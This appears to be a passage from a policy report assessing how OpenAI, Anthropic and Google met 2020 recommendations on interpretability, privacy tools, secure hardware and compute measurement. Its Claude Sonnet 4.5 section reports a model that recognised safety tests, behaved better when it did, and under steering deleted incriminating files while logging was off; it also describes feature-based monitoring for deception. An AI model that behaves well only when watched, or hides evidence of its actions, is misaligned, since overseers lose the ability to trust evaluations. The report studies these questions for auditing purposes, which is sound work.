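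Anthropic used this method in 2024 to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and in 2025 it released tools for tracing the steps an open model takes to reach an answer. OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 in 2024 and published its code, along with trained autoencoders for the much smaller GPT-2. In November 2025 it described small models trained with most of their internal connections set to zero, which made them easier to follow. This is close to the 2020 report's call for more research on models that are interpretable by design.

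Google DeepMind made the largest release of tools. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced autoencoders and related tools for every layer of every model in the Gemma 3 family, Google's open models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For the project, DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Some of the tools are for the chat versions of Gemma, so that researchers can study jailbreaks and refusals. DeepMind said it hoped outsiders would use the tools to audit AI agents and find faults in them.

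Outsiders can use such tools only on models whose weights they have. A researcher who finds a deception feature in Gemma 3 learns something about language models, but still can't check what Google says about Gemini, its main commercial model.

### How Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic used interpretability in its safety assessment. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this "white-box audit", which the company believed was the first of its kind for a leading model.

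The audit addressed a doubt about Anthropic's ordinary safety tests. As training went on, the model said more and more often that it was being tested, and it rarely did anything harmful when it said so. Excluding those test runs would not have helped if the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's researchers first compared an early version of the model with the final one, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's middle layer. In tests that tempted the model to misbehave, several features connected with fake or fictional content were much more active in the final version. The final version therefore seemed to represent these situations more strongly as artificial.

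The researchers then suppressed that internal signal, using ten features and four other directions in the model's internal activity. To get one of these directions, they recorded the activity produced by the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activity produced by the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They pushed the model away from each direction in turn during the tests and counted how often it misbehaved.

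| Test | How often the model said it was a test | Misbehaviour normally | Misbehaviour with the signal suppressed | Older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In one scenario, the model had a chance to delete incriminating files while the company's logging was switched off. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the directions, it deleted the files. Anthropic took this as suggestive evidence that the model had originally refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

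Any strong interference might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also suppressed ten random features by the same amount. The model did not misbehave in any of those runs, which makes general damage a less likely explanation. Damage remains possible, because the researchers chose the strength by trial and error and acknowledged that it might have weakened the model's reasoning in the file-deletion case.

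The features were also poor predictors of the model's behaviour when the researchers did not interfere. They distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance, so the model's recognition that it was being tested probably explains a small part of the difference between runs. The researchers found no sign of sophisticated deception but wrote that their experiments were "far from airtight".

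The audit made the company's safety claim more modest and more believable. A reader who saw only the 0% result would have overestimated how safe the model was. With the signal suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still did at least as well as earlier Claude models, and Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* rightly stressed that the results did not show a secretly misaligned model. But Anthropic did all of this itself, and nobody else has the model's weights, so outsiders can examine the reasoning and the controls but can't repeat the experiment.

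Anthropic has continued the practice. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic extended this work to tests of deception, flattery and biological knowledge. According to *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used features to monitor training. An automated system sampled transcripts, picked out those with unusually high activity in features for concepts such as deception or cheating, and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

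If OpenAI lets Goodfire, one of its evaluators, publish its findings, Goodfire would be the first outside organization to report on the inner workings of OpenAI's most advanced models.

### DeepMind's change of direction

While Anthropic was bringing interpretability into its releases, DeepMind lowered its ambitions for the field. In 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that their DeepMind team would give less priority to research on sparse autoencoders, which had performed disappointingly on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later described a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks.

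In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change by citing Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast that year, wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. He also wrote that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious aim, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, was probably dead.

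This shift brings DeepMind closer to the 2020 recommendation for research that supports risk assessment and auditing. It also lowers expectations of what an auditor could ever prove. If nobody can fully understand a model, an auditor might find a warning sign inside it but couldn't certify that it had no hidden aims.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the new approach, broadly agreed with it but found that DeepMind's researchers had not explained how they would notice if success on the test tasks they use to measure progress no longer had anything to do with safety. DeepMind's December release, Gemma Scope 2, also fits awkwardly with the earlier announcement, since it relies heavily on the autoencoders the team had given lower priority. The two decisions are compatible if DeepMind thinks the tools are still useful to outsiders, who have fewer alternatives.

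### Differential privacy and federated learning

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one record from the results of a computation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* illustrated the idea with a survey in which each person flips a coin. On heads they answer honestly, and on tails they flip again to decide whether to say yes or no. Someone whose true answer is yes will say yes 75% of the time, compared with 25% for someone whose true answer is no. No single answer reveals much, but thousands of answers together give a good estimate of the true share. If 35% of people say yes, for example, the true share is about 20%.

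The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A computation M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. In the coin survey, one person's true answer changes the probability of a "yes" by a factor of three, so ε is about 1.1. The second number, δ (delta), allows for a very small probability that the protection fails. To train a model this way, developers limit how much each example can change it at each step and then add random noise.

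Federated learning protects data by leaving it where it is. A central server sends a model to many phones or organisations, and each one trains it on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. Google has trained its phone keyboard's word suggestions this way. This reduces the risk of a leak from a central database, but the finished model can still memorise and reveal what someone typed, so developers often combine federated learning with differential privacy. It is less relevant to large chatbots, which developers mostly train on text already collected in one place.

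### What Google released and what VaultGemma guarantees

Google has published software for both methods, including TensorFlow Federated, JAX Privacy and a library that calculates how much privacy a training run provides. In 2025 it used the last two to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. This matters because protection added later can't remove private details a model has already memorised.

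VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This means any one training sequence can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from an added term of roughly one in nine billion. This is a worst-case limit, and the real effect is probably much smaller. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even counting near matches. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some text.

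The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be only part of a document, rather than a person. Some documents could appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. Under the standard rule for combining such guarantees, seven copies could raise ε to 14, which permits a change by a factor of more than a million. Most sources supplied fewer than three copies of a document, but someone whose address appears on many web pages has much weaker protection than the headline figure.

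Training VaultGemma with differential privacy also made the model worse. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) tested it separately and measured FactScore, the share of factual statements in a model's answers that are correct. The table combines some of these results with Google's.

| Test (scores in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
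|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E: easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag: choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| FactScore: AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| FactScore: science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues concluded that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 exists because VaultGemma used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. But a company would still have to accept a substantial loss of quality to offer this privacy guarantee in a commercial chatbot.

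Because Google published the model, outsiders could measure that loss. The guarantee is much harder to check. Anyone can read the published method and redo the calculation, but the finished model contains no proof that Google added the right amount of noise in every training step. An outsider could disprove the claim by extracting a lot of private text, but would need access to the training run or a trusted record of it to confirm the claim.

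### Privacy at OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have released a comparable set of tools or a model with a similar guarantee. OpenAI mostly protects its users' data through settings, time limits on storage and contract terms. These can help, but customers have to trust OpenAI to follow them.

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude without staff reading individual conversations. For the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing for signs that the model was expressing happiness or distress, and published the results as percentages and broad groups. Clio relies on language models to leave out identifying details, and on minimum group sizes. These measures probably protect most users well, but they offer no mathematical limit like VaultGemma's, and Anthropic's description is the main evidence of how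 well they work.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also called for common benchmarks, so that outsiders could compare privacy methods and developers could see which ones worked best. In 2020 a few existed for particular methods, such as DPComp for differential privacy. There is still no widely used benchmark for the whole field. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST published guidelines that help buyers judge claims about differential privacy, but they do not rank products.

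VaultGemma's paper, for example, measured quality with ordinary language-model tests and memorisation with a method from Google's earlier work. A rival could report the same ε for a model that protects whole documents or everything one person wrote, which would be a much stronger guarantee than VaultGemma's. A common benchmark would have to set what the guarantee protects before comparing quality.

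### How secure enclaves and remote attestation work

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the operating system can't read its memory. iPhones, for example, use one to store the data needed to recognise their owner's face. The 2018 report raised secure hardware as a research question, and the 2020 report recommended enclaves or something similar on the specialised chips that run large AI models.

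Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what software an enclave is running:

1. As the machine starts, a security component computes a hash of each program it loads.
2. It signs the result with a secret key that outsiders can trace to the hardware's manufacturer.
3. The user's device compares the signed hash with the one it expects.
4. If they match, the device sends its data in encrypted form, and only the enclave can decrypt it.

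A match shows that the server is running a particular program, but not that the program is safe. Somebody still has to read the code to confirm that it doesn't save a copy of the data, so attestation is most useful to the public when the company publishes the software.

By 2020, most demonstrations of machine learning in enclaves had used ordinary processors. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cited a small image-recognition model that took 12.9 minutes for each pass through its training data in an enclave, compared with 12.3 minutes outside one. Its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. The slowdown and loss of accuracy were modest, but leading AI models needed much more computing power than ordinary processors could provide.

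### Confidential computing on AI chips

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, brought these protections to large models. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, explains that the chip can decrypt data inside its own memory, switch off debugging features that might expose the data, and attest to the computation it performs. But a secure chip protects a conversation only if everything between the user and the chip is secure too. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a prototype that protected the whole route from a laptop to an H100. The researchers had to build it themselves because no ready-made code existed.

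OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) proposed six security measures, the first of which was trusted computing for AI chips. OpenAI wanted model weights to stay encrypted until they reached an authorised chip, and users' data to be readable only by the chips serving their request. It called the technology "still nascent" and asked for investment in hardware and software. OpenAI has since advertised for a hardware security architect to work on its trusted-computing requirements with partners. It has also designed its own AI chip with Broadcom and planned to begin deploying it by the end of 2026. OpenAI can now build some of the features it asked others to provide, but the public record doesn't show whether it has.

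Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a more detailed design, in which a small program called the "loader" runs in a protected environment on the server that runs Claude. The loader is the only part of that server that can decrypt prompts or model weights, so the rest can change often without affecting security. A separate key server releases the decryption keys only after the loader proves that it is running approved code.

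Anthropic acknowledged that not all AI chips fully support confidential computing and said it would rely on its cloud providers for part of the protection for now. It also said the work was at an early stage and it couldn't yet predict what features customers might get. A year later *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on running models confidentially on widely available hardware, still described Anthropic's publication as a high-level design.

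Google went further and put the idea into a product, Private AI Compute, which it announced in November 2025. The system runs some Gemini features for phones on Google's own AI chips, in a protected environment that Google says its staff can't see into. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it. Google Cloud also offers business customers software that checks a server's attestation before sending it an encrypted prompt. Smaller developers offer similar checks. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that an independent service run by Intel examines the evidence from Cohere's servers, so customers don't have to rely on Cohere's own assurance.

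Companies have a commercial reason to continue with this work. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that the same enclave can protect users' questions from the provider and the provider's model weights from thieves. But a lab that uses enclaves only to protect its weights improves its own security without giving users anything they can verify. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, data owners can confirm that their data stays confidential only if the system also lets them identify the software and follow what it does with the data; otherwise they have to trust the model's owner.

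### Weaknesses and missing pieces

Enclaves can be breached. The 2020 report noted that researchers had broken some of the assumptions behind them, and OpenAI warned in 2024 that versions for AI chips would have flaws too. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat protections on widely used Intel and AMD processors, and in one case could forge an attestation. Such attacks are impractical for a remote hacker but are a greater concern when the user wants protection from the company hosting the server.

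Large models also run on many chips, and the connections between those chips need protection. In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, a talk at a 2025 security conference, Egan listed securing these connections, protecting memory and making attestation efficient among the unsolved problems. She said that chip makers and cloud companies were developing the solutions "with limited input from the broader security community". The 2020 recommendation had asked industry and academia to develop them together.

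The same hardware could eventually support claims about safety as well as privacy. For example, an AI company might prove to a regulator that a particular answer came from a tested model and not a later version. Purely mathematical proofs of this slow a model down by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, so enclaves look more practical. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed adding open, tamper-resistant mechanisms to AI chips so that countries could verify each other's compliance with AI agreements. None of the three labs is known to offer such proofs to regulators or auditors.

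### What outsiders can check now

| Who | What they can check that they could not in 2020 | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers using Gemma 3 | Which internal features accompany a behaviour | Google's claims about Gemini |
| Researchers using VaultGemma | How much quality private training costs in a modern language model | That Google trained it as described |
| Customers of an attested AI service | That an AI server is running the expected software | The chip maker, the security of the building, and whoever reviewed the code |
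| Readers of Anthropic's system cards | Whether its argument from internal evidence is sound | The evidence itself |

Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude gain almost nothing from any of this. Most of the benefit goes to researchers with open models and to businesses that can afford specialised services.

### Verdicts on interpretability, privacy and hardware

**By the end of 2025, Anthropic and Google had carried out the interpretability recommendation, and OpenAI had partly carried it out.** The recommendation was to support research focused on risk assessment and auditing. Anthropic used its research in a safety assessment, and Google released tools meant for auditing. OpenAI also published important research and tools, but their connection to risk assessment was less clear. The judgment on OpenAI is close because the recommendation didn't say how strong the focus had to be.

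**Google had partly carried out the recommendation on privacy tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic are rated "not done".** Google developed, shared and used a substantial set of tools, but without the common performance standards that the report recommended. OpenAI and Anthropic may use similar methods privately, but the recommendation also asked developers to share their tools, and a shared set would be easy to find.

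**Google and Anthropic partly carried out the recommendation on secure hardware, but it is unclear whether OpenAI did.** Google built protections into a service that runs on its own chips, and Anthropic helped write public guidance, although there is little sign that either worked closely with academics on this work. OpenAI called for the technology but has not shown what it built. Nvidia deserves much of the credit for the hardware, since its chips made confidential computing practical for large models.

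## Measuring compute and giving academics access to it

The last two recommendations from 2020 concern computing power. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gave the example of an auditor who discovers a company's undisclosed work by noticing that the company has more computing power than it reported using on the audited project. Checking claims about a large model can also take a lot of computing power, and universities have much less of it than companies do.

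In 2020, labs often published the compute behind their research papers, but they counted it in different ways. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* therefore recommended that one or more labs count all the compute relevant to a single project, as far as feasible, and report whether others could use the same method. It acknowledged that this would cost money, that the results might mean little to non-experts, and that companies would have to balance openness against commercial secrecy.

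### The standard estimate for GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), a month after the report. An appendix explains how the company estimated the compute for training:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which brings the total to six. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

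6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The published figure is 3.14 × 10²³, because the exact parameter count is slightly below 175 billion. The calculation takes seconds for anyone who knows the two inputs, but it leaves a lot out.

| Left out of the estimate | Size |
|---|---|
| Attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another | Usually under 10% of the total, according to OpenAI |
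| The seven smaller models in the GPT-3 family | About 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 14% of the largest model's total, if one adds up their published figures |
| Failed runs, restarts and abandoned experiments | Not published |
| Collecting, filtering or generating training data | Not published |
| Later training, for example to follow instructions | Not covered, since OpenAI did this after the paper |
| Answering users' requests | Not published |

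The training that follows a model's initial training on text matters much more now than it did in 2020. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the initial training used 90% to 99% of a model's total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers have since added methods that can use much more compute, such as generating artificial training data and rewarding a model for solving problems.

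In that kind of reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each problem and learns from the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it. Some methods also run the answer through an older copy of the model for comparison, which adds two more.

If a developer had a model the size of GPT-3 write 16 answers of 10,000 tokens to each of a million problems, the standard estimate would leave out all of the compute used. At ten operations per parameter per token, that would be 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost as much as GPT-3's original training.

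Many newer models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate should count only those. *ÜberWeb* (2026) does this for Trinity Large, an open model that uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, and gets 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who knew only the total number of parameters would get a figure about 30 times too high.

### The search for a fuller account

OpenAI's most detailed public account of one project's compute, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), predates the recommendation. It describes how the company trained a system to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI divided the project into segments, measured the compute per step in each and added them up. The total was 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days (about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP) by the time the system played the world champions in April 2019.

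That total covered only "optimization", the step in which the system learns from its games, and OpenAI wrote that this was a relatively small part of the compute budget. The total also left out work the team discarded when it restarted from an earlier point. OpenAI advised readers to take the number "with a large grain of salt". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cited this project to show how hard it is to account for compute, so the coauthors evidently wanted a more complete figure.

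*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) is the closest either coauthoring lab later came to carrying out the recommendation on measuring compute. Google's researchers measured the data for several of their own models, and OpenAI supplied figures for GPT-3, including its total FLOP and the speed and power use of its chips. Training GPT-3 used an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and caused emissions equivalent to an estimated 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These figures are more informative than a FLOP total alone, and the table comparing several models shows that the method can work across companies. But the GPT-3 figures cover only the model's training, not the whole project.

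Both labs later published less about their training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) still listed 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Google's PaLM, about eight times GPT-3's total. In 2023 OpenAI withheld the compute for GPT-4, and Google stopped giving totals for its flagship models. Anthropic appears never to have published a total for any Claude model.

Meta, which had no staff among the coauthors, disclosed much more. In 2022 it released the logbook for OPT-175B, a model about as large as GPT-3, with records of at least 35 manual restarts. It estimated that experiments and downtime roughly doubled the total cost.

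In 2024, Meta published a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training the largest version of Llama 3.1 and, separately, 30.84 million hours of chip time. Outsiders can check these figures against each other, which they could not do with a FLOP total alone. At full speed, the chips could have done about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so they must have averaged about 35% of their maximum. That is plausible, since Meta reported 38% to 43% while training was running, and the 466 interruptions it counted in one 54-day period would have lowered the average.

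The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab, came closest to what the 2020 report recommended. In 2025 its researchers published an account of the energy use, carbon emissions and water consumption of a series of their language models, covering development as well as the final training runs. Development had about half as much environmental impact as the training runs. If GPT-3 had similar overheads to OPT or Ai2's models, the whole project would have used between 4.7 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. This estimate is rough because the ratios measure cost and environmental impact rather than operations.

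Google returned to the subject in August 2025, this time measuring the energy consumed when people use its AI. It reported that the median text prompt in the Gemini app took 0.24 watt-hours. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The higher figure also includes ordinary processors, memory, cooling and idle machines kept ready in case demand rises.

This is the kind of careful accounting the report was meant to encourage, and Google proposed the method as a model for others. However, the method omits training, and Google did not publish the number of prompts, so nobody can use it to calculate Gemini's total energy use.

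| Account | Final training run | Failed runs and experiments | Use by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-3, 2020 | FLOP | No | No |
| OpenAI on GPT-4, 2023 | No | No | No |
| Meta on Llama 3.1, 2024 | FLOP and chip-hours | A count of interruptions, but no compute for experiments | No |
| Ai2 on its own models, 2025 | Energy, carbon and water | Yes | Simulated |
| Google on Gemini, 2025 | No | No | Energy for the median text prompt |

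### Industry guidance and EU reporting

The Frontier Model Forum published guidance on counting training compute in May 2024 to help companies and governments decide which models are powerful enough to need extra safety measures. The *Issue Brief* therefore recommends that companies count only operations that contribute to the final model's abilities, leaving out discarded versions and calculations repeated only to save memory.

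The Forum's rules make sense for that purpose, because an abandoned experiment does not make the finished model more dangerous. But they would make the audit in the 2020 example unworkable. A company could use as much compute on abandoned versions as on the final model and report only half of the total. The auditor would see a large gap between the company's capacity and its report, but could not tell whether it came from abandoned experiments or a hidden project.

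The Forum accepts compute figures either calculated from the model's design or estimated from the number of chips and how long they ran. It allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. OpenAI's calculation for GPT-3 might not meet that standard because it left out attention, which alone could account for more than 5%. The Forum also wants companies to report only the best variant of each underlying model every six months.

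EU law now requires more than the labs had volunteered. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the European market have had to document the compute and energy used in training and give the figures to the AI Office on request. They must also notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, training compute includes later training and the generation of synthetic data, both of which the standard estimate leaves out.

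However, the companies do not have to publish these figures. The AI Office can act as a check on the companies, as the 2020 report suggested an auditor might, but academics and journalists know no more about closed models than they did before.

### What outsiders can estimate

In 2026, outsiders mostly have to estimate a closed model's training compute from the hardware used to train it. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's maximum speed, the fraction of that speed the chips achieved and the length of the training run.

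Suppose a lab trained a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training. If the chips ran for 90 days at 40% of that speed, the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But 60 days at 30% would give 1.5 × 10²⁶, and 120 days at 50% would give 5.1 × 10²⁶. Even when the number of chips is known, the highest of these estimates is more than three times the lowest.

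The number of chips is usually uncertain too. Satellite pictures and planning documents can show the size of a data centre, but not how much of it was used to train a particular model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based partly on leaks and press reports. OpenAI never confirmed the estimate.

Such estimates can show that a leading model has probably passed the EU's threshold, but an auditor could not rely on them to tell whether a company hid a project, because the project's compute could easily fall within the margin of error.

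### Public computing for academics

The 2020 report described several ways academics could use government-funded computing to check companies' claims. They might build open alternatives to commercial models, run their own copies of a model to test it, use AI to search for faults, or repeat a training run to verify the company's compute figure.

The US, the UK and the EU have all set up programmes since then.

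| Programme | Public money | Size | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | $35 million over five years for an operations centre; computing comes from agencies and companies | Over 800 research projects since January 2024 | Moving from a pilot to a long-term service, without a permanent basis in law |
| UK: AI Research Resource | About £300 million at first; over £1 billion planned by 2030 | About 5,400 AI chips in Bristol and over 1,000 in Cambridge | Both machines running by the end of 2025 |
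| EU: EuroHPC supercomputers and AI Factories | About €10 billion from the EU and its members for 2021–2027 | 19 AI Factories chosen by the end of 2025; about 24,000 AI chips in the largest machine | The largest machine opened in September 2025; many AI Factories still under construction |

The American programme is the most relevant to the coauthoring labs, since both contribute to it. A federal task force recommended in January 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years. The pilot that followed was much smaller. For the 2026 budget year, the Senate committee proposed $30 million for it (Council of Graduate Schools, *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025), and the House committee proposed $25 million (Council of Graduate Schools, *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025). Neither is the final figure, but $30 million would be about 7%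 of the yearly average the task force recommended.

The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, according to Kelley (2026) in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. In September the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, announced the operations centre that will help turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs the centre with a partner in Texas. The pilot helped about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*.

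The $35 million pays for staff, coordination and support. It can't fund research or buy computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Under a separate $100 million programme for up to ten regional hubs, NSF will also pay for coordination and training, while universities, states, charities and companies are expected to provide the computing. NAIRR therefore still depends partly on the corporate goodwill that the 2020 report described as unreliable.

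NAIRR also lacks a secure legal basis. Senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it by statute, but Congress had not passed it, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. NSF's budget may also be cut. President Trump requested about $4 billion for 2027, compared with $8.75 billion the year before, and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026).

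In July 2026 the U.S. government pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly funded research, but Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal science funding was set to fall the following year. Much of the AI money could go to science that uses AI, such as drug discovery, which would not help anyone check an AI company's claims.

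The labs' contributions to NAIRR have been modest. When the pilot opened, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society, and up to $250,000 for work at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers access to Claude. By comparison, Nvidia promised about $30 million and Microsoft about $20 million. OpenAI's offer fits the purpose of the 2020 recommendation unusually well, but researchers can use the credits only on OpenAI's service.

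The UK gave its AI Safety Institute priority access to the national machines, so some of that computing directly supports checks on companies' models. The EU's AI Factories serve start-ups and other businesses as well as universities, and academic scrutiny of AI companies is not their main purpose.

### How far public computing goes

Governments have made progress in giving academics compute but remain far behind AI companies. The largest public allocation for an academic language model went to BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes the planning for it. A million hours on the supercomputer's GPUs, the type of chip most researchers use for AI, would provide about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% of the chips' maximum speed. This is more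 than GPT-3 needed, but about 1.2% of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model two years later.

The UK's Bristol machine could repeat GPT-3's training in about two days if nobody else used it and its chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. Under the same conditions, Llama 3.1 would take nearly seven months, and the hypothetical run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about four and a half years. Governments have built enough capacity to check the claims companies made in 2020, but companies now use far more compute. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the training compute of notable models doubles about every five months.

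Few academics have anything like a national supercomputer to themselves. The same paper cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Repeating GPT-3's training on four H100 chips would take about six years, and repeating Llama 3.1's would take over 700. The survey had only about 50 respondents, so the 85% figure could be off.

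Institution-wide figures also suggest that academics have to share GPUs. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users. Those users work in all fields and many do not need a GPU, but one AI researcher who uses 100 GPUs for a month leaves far fewer for everyone else.

Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said the agency "will be priced out of" the most powerful computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wanted researchers to have broad access to computing one level below that, close enough to the top that they could test an idea and then see it grow.

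Academics may be able to do much of the checking the 2020 report wanted with less compute than the leading labs use. Testing a model for biased answers does not require retraining it, and a small team can study the inner workings of an open model. More compute does not always produce better scholarship either. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers using more compute tended to receive more citations, but *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that this was not guaranteed among papers at leading language-technology conferences. However, citations do not measure whether academics can verify a company's claims. To check how much compute a training run needed, or which data made a model safer, academics may have to repeat much of the work.

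### The labs' own schemes

AI companies also give academics direct access to their models or chips. The terms below are those the companies advertised publicly, mostly in 2025.

| Scheme | Who can apply | What they get | Use for checking claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers with a suitable project | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Can test how models behave |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | API credits | Can test how Claude behaves |
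| Anthropic AI for Science | Scientists with an approved project | Up to $20,000 in API credits over six months | Mainly meant for other sciences |
| Google TPU Research Cloud | Researchers whom Google accepts | Free time on Google's AI chips | Can repeat published methods or study open models |

Under its publication policy, OpenAI welcomes papers about its API, including ones that find weaknesses, safety problems or bias, and doesn't require authors to notify it before publication. Google expects people who use its free chips to share their research publicly. These conditions are much better for outside scrutiny than the confidentiality agreements in the biology bounties.

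The credits still allow only some kinds of checks. A researcher can use them to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but can't see its training data, count its FLOP or confirm that the company trained it as described. OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers to reverse-engineer their models or use the outputs to build competing models, which rules out some attempts at replication. Researchers whose tests might break other rules face the legal risks that the safe-harbour proposal was meant to address.

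A provider can also withdraw the model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of its original Codex model three days' notice that it would shut it down. About 100 academic papers had used Codex, and nobody would have been able to repeat their experiments. After researchers complained, OpenAI changed its mind and kept Codex available through its researcher programme, so the experiments could still be repeated.

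Researchers who win an award cannot always use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programmes in September 2026, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic. Nine stated who could apply, and five were restricted to certain types of institution. But six did not state how long access would last, and seven published no measure of how people used their access or what they achieved.

Lavinda also described her own experience with a 25-seat award. Her university required a review even for free AI tools, and 18 days after requesting one she had received only an automatic ticket. Her evidence is limited, because one case cannot establish how common such delays are and she used AI models to classify the programmes' terms. Still, the missing information makes it hard to know what the labs' programmes achieve. Anthropic, for example, announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific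 research groups, but that figure does not include how many scientists ever used one.

### Verdicts on compute

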